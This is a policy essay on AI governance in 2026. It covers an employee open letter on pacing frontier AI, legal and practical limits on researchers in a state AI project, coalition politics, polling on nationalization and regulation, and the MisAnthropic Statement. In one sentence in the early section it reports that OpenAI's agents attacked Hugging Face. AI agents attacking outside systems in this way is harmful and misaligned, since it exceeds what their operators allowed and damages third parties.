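In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It had 1,171 signatures at first and about 1,337 by the time Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who had signed it, wrote about it in *Import AI 467*. He called the problem one of collective action, because no company or country wants to slow down alone.

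The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this is why so many people signed, because they could support preparing for a slowdown without agreeing that it was time for one. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories' views differed widely. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped that the new tools would not become excessive.

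The letter was also safe to sign. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it, so employees who did the same were hardly defying their employers. Nobody promised to stop work if the government did nothing. An earlier letter from nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees took more courage to sign, because it asked their companies to refuse the military terms that Anthropic had rejected. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* notes that both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept a similar arrangement at the time.

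The companies were the quickest to respond to the July letter. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told CNN they supported its aim, while Meta declined to comment. Altman said that week that companies might have to pace AI development, but he might have said the same without the letter. OpenAI had revealed its agents' attack on Hugging Face a few days earlier, and *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that this incident had shaken him.

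The White House accord followed two months later. It commits companies to internal controls, a team that checks those controls, outside auditors, and a board committee that reviews the audits (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). The committees are to meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA. In Congress, more than two dozen House members had joined a new AI safety caucus by the end of November. Representative Lori Trahan was also reworking a bill to add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

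None of these accounts credits the letter, and the summer's incidents and the November elections could explain much of what happened. The government also had not announced the international effort that the employees requested, though Trump's promised "joint guardrails" with Xi might grow into one. The letter's clearest achievement was getting two leading companies to say publicly that they might need to slow down.

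### Clearance, citizenship and review

Employees of a secret state project could not organise such a letter openly. Officials might keep the list of signatures secret, much as Groves kept Szilard's petition from the president.

A security clearance also makes dissent easier to punish. The government can suspend an employee's clearance without proving misconduct, and she then can't do her job. The Supreme Court ruled in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that an employee who loses a job this way generally cannot have the merits of the clearance decision reviewed on appeal. If only the state builds frontier AI, she can't move to a rival company either.

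Prepublication review can restrict what a researcher publishes long after she leaves a state project. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without first submitting it to the agency for the review he had agreed to. The government did not claim that the book contained secrets, but in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court let it take everything he earned from the book because he had broken his agreement.

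Even speaking to Congress could become difficult for researchers. A November 2026 order requires government contractors to report requests from Congress and withhold whatever the administration considers privileged, or risk losing their contracts, according to *Trump exec order pushes White House as gatekeeper between contractors and Congress* (Wakeman, 2026). If companies built AGI under contract, managers would have a strong reason to discourage engineers from answering a senator's questions. Milder forms of state control already involve secrecy. In August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many details of a new government process for advanced AI were confidential.

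Citizenship rules would exclude some researchers and pressure others. Christian Ryan, an Anthropic employee who signed the July letter, described himself as a foreign national. Researchers whose visas depended on the project might have to leave the country if they resigned, so they would hesitate to object.

Such rules do not always improve security. The wartime agreement between Roosevelt and Churchill admitted only British subjects to the British team, because the Americans trusted British vetting. Britain therefore naturalised Frisch, Peierls and Klaus Fuchs almost overnight, according to the Nuclear Museum. Rotblat refused to be naturalised, and Groves made an exception for him. The security officers then built their false case against Rotblat, although the spy was Fuchs, who had met the citizenship requirement.

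Before signing anything, a researcher could publish a short list of events that would make her resign, such as officials restarting a training run that failed its safety tests. If she later left and refused to comment, outsiders would have some idea why without her revealing a secret. Officials might object to the list or make her give a false reason for leaving, as officials did with Rotblat, so she should consult a lawyer about both risks before she starts.

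### Joining alone, together or with allies outside

A researcher who joins alone can start quickly and choose a post where she would make a large difference. But she has little bargaining power, and the project can replace her if she objects. Joining alone suits someone who wants to find technical faults better than someone who hopes to change the project's aims.

Researchers could ask for more as a group than individually. Forty of them might agree to join only if the project accepted certain safety rules, and to leave together if 30 of them judged that it had broken one. They would have to write the agreement before they had access to secrets, and define a breach by events that all of them could see. They should also check whether they would be federal employees, who may not legally strike. In 1981 President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 air traffic controllers for striking. Officials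 might treat a joint resignation as a strike, though it is not obviously one.

The third option is for some researchers to join the project, to find faults and advise the managers, while others stay outside to testify, publish and campaign, as the atomic scientists did in 1945 and 1946. This only works if enough skilled people stay outside. If 100 people can properly test a frontier model and 90 of them join the project, Congress, the courts, the press and allied governments have to share the other 10. Those who join also need a lawful way to report a danger to someone independent, such as a congressional investigator with a clearance. Otherwise those outside would be guessing, and any well-informed criticism could make officials suspect the researchers inside of leaking.

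Groups seldom leave a project when the time comes to do so. Rotblat asked his Manhattan Project colleagues why they had stayed after the German threat faded. Most often, they said they were curious whether the bomb would work and wanted to wait for the test before debating its use. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He believed most scientists had no moral doubts and were content to let others decide how to use their work. Researchers close to building the first superintelligence would have the same reasons to stay, and rivalry with China could take the place of the war with Japan.

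Researchers who want to leave also wait for each other to go first. Suppose ten researchers all want to leave. One will go regardless, another will go once one person has left, a third once two have, and so on. If they can all see who leaves and why, all ten go. If a pay rise keeps the researcher who was waiting for one departure, only one person goes. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used an example like this to show how one person's choice can decide what a crowd does. Secrecy about why people leave has the same effect as the pay rise, because nobody follows a colleague who seems to be leaving for family reasons.

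A written agreement helps with this waiting problem, and savings or a guaranteed job elsewhere would make researchers less afraid for their careers. Neither would make them less curious or less worried about China. Groups sometimes leave when they have somewhere to go. Several senior employees left OpenAI around the end of 2020, partly because of disagreements over safety, and founded Anthropic. But this added another competitor to the race, and people who left a state monopoly could not found a rival.

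A researcher should therefore probably turn down the job if it looks worthwhile only because she could resign later, since by then she may have as many reasons to stay as Rotblat's colleagues did.

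## What backing state control costs advocates in allies and party support

Safety advocates are too few to pass a law by themselves, so they need support from legislators, donors and campaign groups with other priorities. Publicly backing state control would attract some of these potential allies and put off others. Many advocates expect that backing it would lose them more support than it gained, but opposing it can also lose them support because it may look like siding with the companies.

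### Possible allies and their reasons

In August 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (no relation to the senator, whose plan they criticise) made a left-wing case for public ownership. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes that the government take over both companies if they fail as businesses. Research would move to something like national laboratories, and local or regional utilities would run the data centres. The laboratories would limit training according to its costs and benefits to the public, which a safety advocate would welcome. But Schneier and Sanders call replacing people with AGI a "fanciful and anti-social goal", so their laboratories might not prepare for superintelligence at all. Their plan also depends on a market collapse, and three months after they proposed it, investors valued Anthropic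 at about $1.5 trillion.

Ackerman's case for nationalization, published in October, rests on a dislike of oligarchs and does not depend on a collapse. National-security conservatives have different reasons for wanting state control. The congressional commission that called for an AGI Manhattan Project wanted to beat China, and Defense Secretary Hegseth wanted Claude without Anthropic's restrictions.

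Free-market groups oppose all of this. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute rejects both "hard" nationalization, meaning outright government ownership, and "soft" nationalization, by which he means equity stakes and profit-sharing deals. He thinks officials would end up choosing which companies and technical methods succeed, and that competition does this better. He would deal with AI's problems through broad taxes and laws that apply to everyone.

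Civil libertarians worry more about what the state does with AI than about who owns it. Some safety advocates share this concern. In February, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for domestic mass surveillance, the physicist Max Tegmark praised the company. But he argued in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026) that basic rights should not depend on a company's internal policy, and asked Congress to write such limits into law.

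The companies want rules they can tolerate. According to Fortune (2026), one of Anthropic's co-founders even argued for giving outsiders the power to block harmful decisions, which falls far short of calling for a state takeover.

| Group | Main aim | What it would want from the state | Likely conflict with advocates of a slower pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing supporters of public ownership | Public control of wealth and power | Public laboratories, or shares with votes | A public fund loses money when AI slows down |
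| National-security conservatives | Military advantage over China | Access to the best models, and secrecy | They want faster progress |
| Free-market groups | Competition and innovation | General laws and taxes, no ownership | They distrust powers to stop a training run |
| Civil libertarians | Freedom from surveillance and censorship | Limits on government use of AI | They distrust the monitoring that a slowdown needs |
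| AI companies | Revenue and predictable rules | Testing rules, perhaps a small public stake | They want to keep building |

### What each ally would build

Suppose a public laboratory finishes a model that writes excellent software and finds flaws in military networks, but behaves suspiciously in one safety test. A director who wants public profits would sell access to businesses quickly. A director who wants military advantage would give the model to the Pentagon and keep it from customers, some of whom might be spies. A director who wants a slower pace would wait until researchers had explained the test result, which could take months. If the three ran the laboratory together, they would probably vote two to one against waiting.

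Senator Sanders's bill contains a similar conflict. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, published by his office, quotes him as saying that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". His fund could use its votes to do that. But if a pause cut the fund's value by 20 percent, it would lose $1.4 trillion, or about $4,000 for each American, and its managers would have to explain the loss to people expecting payments.

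Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) raises the same concern as Kalash, that a state with a stake in AI companies will be lenient with them. Its example is Norway, where it says the government's dependence on oil companies has held back climate policy.

Prohibitions have more cross-party support. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, both signed a declaration that Tegmark's institute organised in 2026. AI Productivity's *Pro-Human AI Declaration Unites Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Against AI Monopolies* reports that it calls for compulsory shutdown mechanisms, criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause harm, and a ban on superintelligence until there is a consensus on safety. Bannon and Rice would probably disagree about who should run a government laboratory, but they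 can support a ban without settling that.

### The parties and the presidency

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, called the senator's plan a "stupidity tax" and warned of a "Central Government AI". Forethought also fears a government monopoly on the best models, although its researchers want much more safety regulation than Sacks does. Sacks's warning applies more to a merged state project than to the senator's bill, which would leave the companies separate. But he is partly right about the bill, because half the votes in every leading developer would give the fund's managers a great deal of influence over all of them.

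Trump has his own plans for public stakes. His commerce secretary favours a sovereign wealth fund, while his treasury secretary would put the shares into Trump Accounts, the government's savings accounts for children (Fortune, 2026). In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), Mike Masnick accuses Trump's supporters of hypocrisy because technology investors were furious about Biden's AI policies, which consisted of guidelines and voluntary agreements, but kept quiet when Trump took stakes in US Steel and Intel and began talking about doing the same with AI companies. Masnick sees OpenAI's proposed 5 percent stake, which would have been worth about $42.6 billion, as a payment to keep Trump from attacking the company rather than a gift to the public.

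Masnick's main example is the investor Marc Andreessen, who said on a podcast that socialism never works and later joined a Pentagon policy board. The silence of a few investors with business in Washington does not show what Republicans in general think. Sacks and Thierer opposed Biden-style controls and also spoke out against public stakes under Trump.

Some people on the left, by contrast, turn against state control when Trump is president. Readers of Schneier's blog told him the present administration would use nationalized AI companies for authoritarian control. One liked the idea in principle but saw no sign that this government would act for the common good, and thought the proposal might help other parties prepare. These are only blog comments, but Democrats in Congress could easily reason the same way and vote against a state project in 2027 that they would support under a president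 of their own party.

Voters seem steadier than politicians and investors, at least on regulation. In spring 2024, under Biden, a University of Maryland survey found that very large majorities in both parties supported giving the federal government broad powers over AI. The same researchers again found strong support in both parties in 2025, under Trump, according to RCR Wireless' *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation* (2025). The two surveys used different samples, so comparing them could miss small shifts in opinion.

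### What polls show about ownership and control

In a June 2026 poll by the research firm Verasight, 69 percent of people supported requiring the big AI companies to transfer half their stock to a public sovereign wealth fund, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half*. Verasight's chief executive said people see such a fund as a way to return the gains from AI to society. People who want a share of those gains may not want the government to run the companies.

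Other polls cover regulation. The table includes a University of Massachusetts poll described by Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025) in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, and recent polls reported in Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

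| View | Poll | Sample | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must transfer half their stock to a public fund | Verasight, June 2026 | 1,690 adults | 69% | — | — |
| The government should certify AI models | University of Maryland, July–August 2025 | 1,202 adults | 79% | 84% | 81% |
| The government should audit AI already in use | The same survey | 1,202 adults | 78% | 82% | 78% |
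| The government should strictly regulate AI | University of Massachusetts, April 2025 | National sample | 58% | 54% | 66% |
| Rules should put the public interest before innovation | Fox News, May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | 80% | 77% | 83% |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, October 2026 | National sample of adults | 64% | about half | about three-quarters |

Republicans supported certification and audits slightly more than Democrats did, but were less keen on "strict" regulation. The word "strict" may explain part of the difference, since the surveys were only a few months apart. An advocate who wants Republican votes should probably describe a specific power, such as certifying a model before release, rather than call for strict regulation in general.

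None of these questions is about merging the developers or putting a president in charge of AGI, but the Fox News poll gives a hint of how people might answer one that was. About half of voters assigned the federal government a great deal of responsibility for AI, and slightly more assigned the same to the technology industry, so there was no clear demand for the government to replace the companies. Voters also split evenly on whether the United States should coordinate AI rules with other countries, with six in ten Democrats wanting to coordinate and six in ten Republicans wanting to act alone. That split is bad news for advocates who want a state project mainly to make a deal with China.

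Neither party has a clear advantage on AI yet. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found in September 2026 that voters gave Democrats a significant advantage on the issue. An AP-NORC poll a few weeks later found that few Americans thought either party had one, though 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. The Democratic pollster David Shor, quoted in Zvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, ranked AI only 22nd of 39 issues by importance to voters, even after a sharp rise. Legislators could therefore ignore the polls on AI without much risk, but they might find it harder to ignore a donor or party leader who disliked state control.

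### Why Republican votes matter

If all the Democrats in the new Congress, including at least 56 senators, voted for a testing law, they would still need up to 4 Republican senators to reach 60 votes. To override a veto, they would need up to 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives.

Suppose 12 Republican senators would vote for such a law, and two of them change their minds because its best-known supporters also want to nationalize the companies. The law would still pass the Senate with 66 votes but could no longer survive Trump's veto. Losing a few allies would matter much less if Trump were willing to sign the law.

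### Campaign money

The AI industry's money could make Republican votes harder to get. In August 2025 a political committee called Leading the Future announced more than $100 million in pledges to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Its backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In February 2026 Anthropic said it would give $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Both sums are early commitments, not totals for the 2026 elections.

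The money also went into a fight over regulation, not state ownership. An advocate who called for nationalization would probably face the same opponents as one who called for testing rules. She might also lose some of her own side's funding, since Anthropic would be very unlikely to pay for a campaign to nationalize it. But spending does not measure how many votes a campaign changed, and the Democratic gains in November had many possible causes.

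### The MisAnthropic Statement

Safety advocates also disagree about the companies themselves. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It makes three charges:

- Anthropic warns that AI which improves itself could escape human control and concentrate power, but is racing to build it first.
- The company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public.
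- It has quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for rules that serve its own interests.

The statement concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and asks readers to reject its attempt to gain power.

There is good evidence for part of this. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that in February Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if it lacked adequate safeguards. In its filing for investors, the company described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next. But Anthropic published the new policy, so the word "quietly" is unfair. The lobbying charge is harder to judge. The Center for AI Safety says the company tried to weaken bills in California and New York, but the statement itself gives no examples. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) points out that the statement is also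 not a technical test of Anthropic's models.

The statement's website listed about 90 signatories. They include Tegmark, Nate Soares of MIRI, leaders of the campaign groups PauseAI and ControlAI, and Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who had moved from Google DeepMind to Britain's AI Safety Institute. Others have little to do with AI safety, such as the psychologist Steven Pinker, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the novelists Joanne Harris and Chuck Wendig. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for faster AI development, also signed. Dellinger (2026) explains in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* that Verdon fears Anthropic will use safety rules to hold back its competitors. Tegmark wants the government to ban superintelligence. Both could sign because the statement doesn't call for a law, a state project or a particular limit on development.

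Some people who broadly agreed did not sign. Nathan Lambert, who promotes openly published models, thought Anthropic was seeking power but found the wording too strong. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said many safety groups had agreed in private but feared for their relationships or future funding. He did not name them, so nobody can check how many there were. If he is right, criticising a company can put an advocate's relationships or funding at risk, even without a call for the state to take over.

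### Tegmark's two camps

Tegmark divides people in AI safety into two camps. He says one camp thinks superintelligence is inevitable and wants its own company or country to build it first, as safely as possible. The other opposes the race because superintelligence might be uncontrollable, end freedom or kill everyone. According to Tegmark, the racing camp tends to favour voluntary commitments, while its opponents want binding standards like those for new medicines, which a company cannot sell until independent experts have approved them.

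He uses two public statements to show the split. In 2023 members of both camps, including Altman and Amodei, signed a sentence calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for building it. Tegmark says he invited the chief executive of every American frontier developer to sign, and none did. He adds that one employee of a leading company would have signed but feared for his career.

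Tegmark's division does not fit the dispute over state control well. Aschenbrenner belongs with the racers, because he wants the American government to build superintelligence before China does. Someone who wants a ban may oppose that project but still need a powerful state to enforce the ban. Amodei wants binding tests but also wants to keep building, so he fits neither camp neatly. An advocate who says only that she supports "state control" could therefore alarm people in both camps, because some would hear a call for a race and others a call for a ban.

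### Measured losses and predicted ones

Verasight's poll comes closest to measuring how much support a plan loses through an unpopular association. When the question mentioned Senator Sanders, support for the stock transfer fell to 64 percent, according to Gizmodo. If Verasight gave each version to half its sample, chance alone would produce a gap of 5 points or more about one time in thirty. So the drop is probably real but small, and the plan still had a large majority. But the poll tested the effect of a left-wing senator's name on a plan for sharing wealth, and supporting a state AGI project may affect a safety group quite differently.

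Predictions of larger losses may well be right about free-market groups, since Thierer rejects every form of public ownership. But some critics on the right already accuse advocates of wanting total control. An article in Dossier claims that Anthropic and its critics behind *The MisAnthropic Statement* all want to take power from individuals and give it to a central authority. Trump has called the idea that AI will take over the world a hoax, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*. Advocates have little goodwill to lose with people who think this way. They have more to lose with Republicans who like certification and audits but would be frightened off by nationalization.

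Appearing to side with the companies could also lose advocates support. Zvi reports polling in which respondents wanted AI chief executives to hold power even less than they wanted politicians to. In the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), analysts suggest that the companies' warnings help them win public favour and shape the rules before selling shares. Sarah Shoker, a former OpenAI team leader, says that talk of extinction also draws attention away from present harms such as military use. ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* accuses Anthropic of signalling concern to people who fear AI and optimism to investors. A safety group that opposes nationalization while taking money from Anthropic's employees would have trouble convincing a left-wing legislator that its donors had not influenced its view.

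These risks affect different relationships, so a group has to know which ones it needs. Endorsing public ownership would be the bigger risk for a group that mainly briefs Republican senators, while keeping close to Anthropic could be the bigger risk for one that works with trade unions and Senator Sanders.

A safety group could replace some of the guesswork with a fairly cheap experiment. It could ask 1,000 Republican voters whether they support a law requiring tests of AI models, and ask another 1,000 the same question after telling them that the law's supporters also want a state AGI project. If about 80 percent supported the law on its own, a survey of this size would probably detect a drop of 5 points or more.
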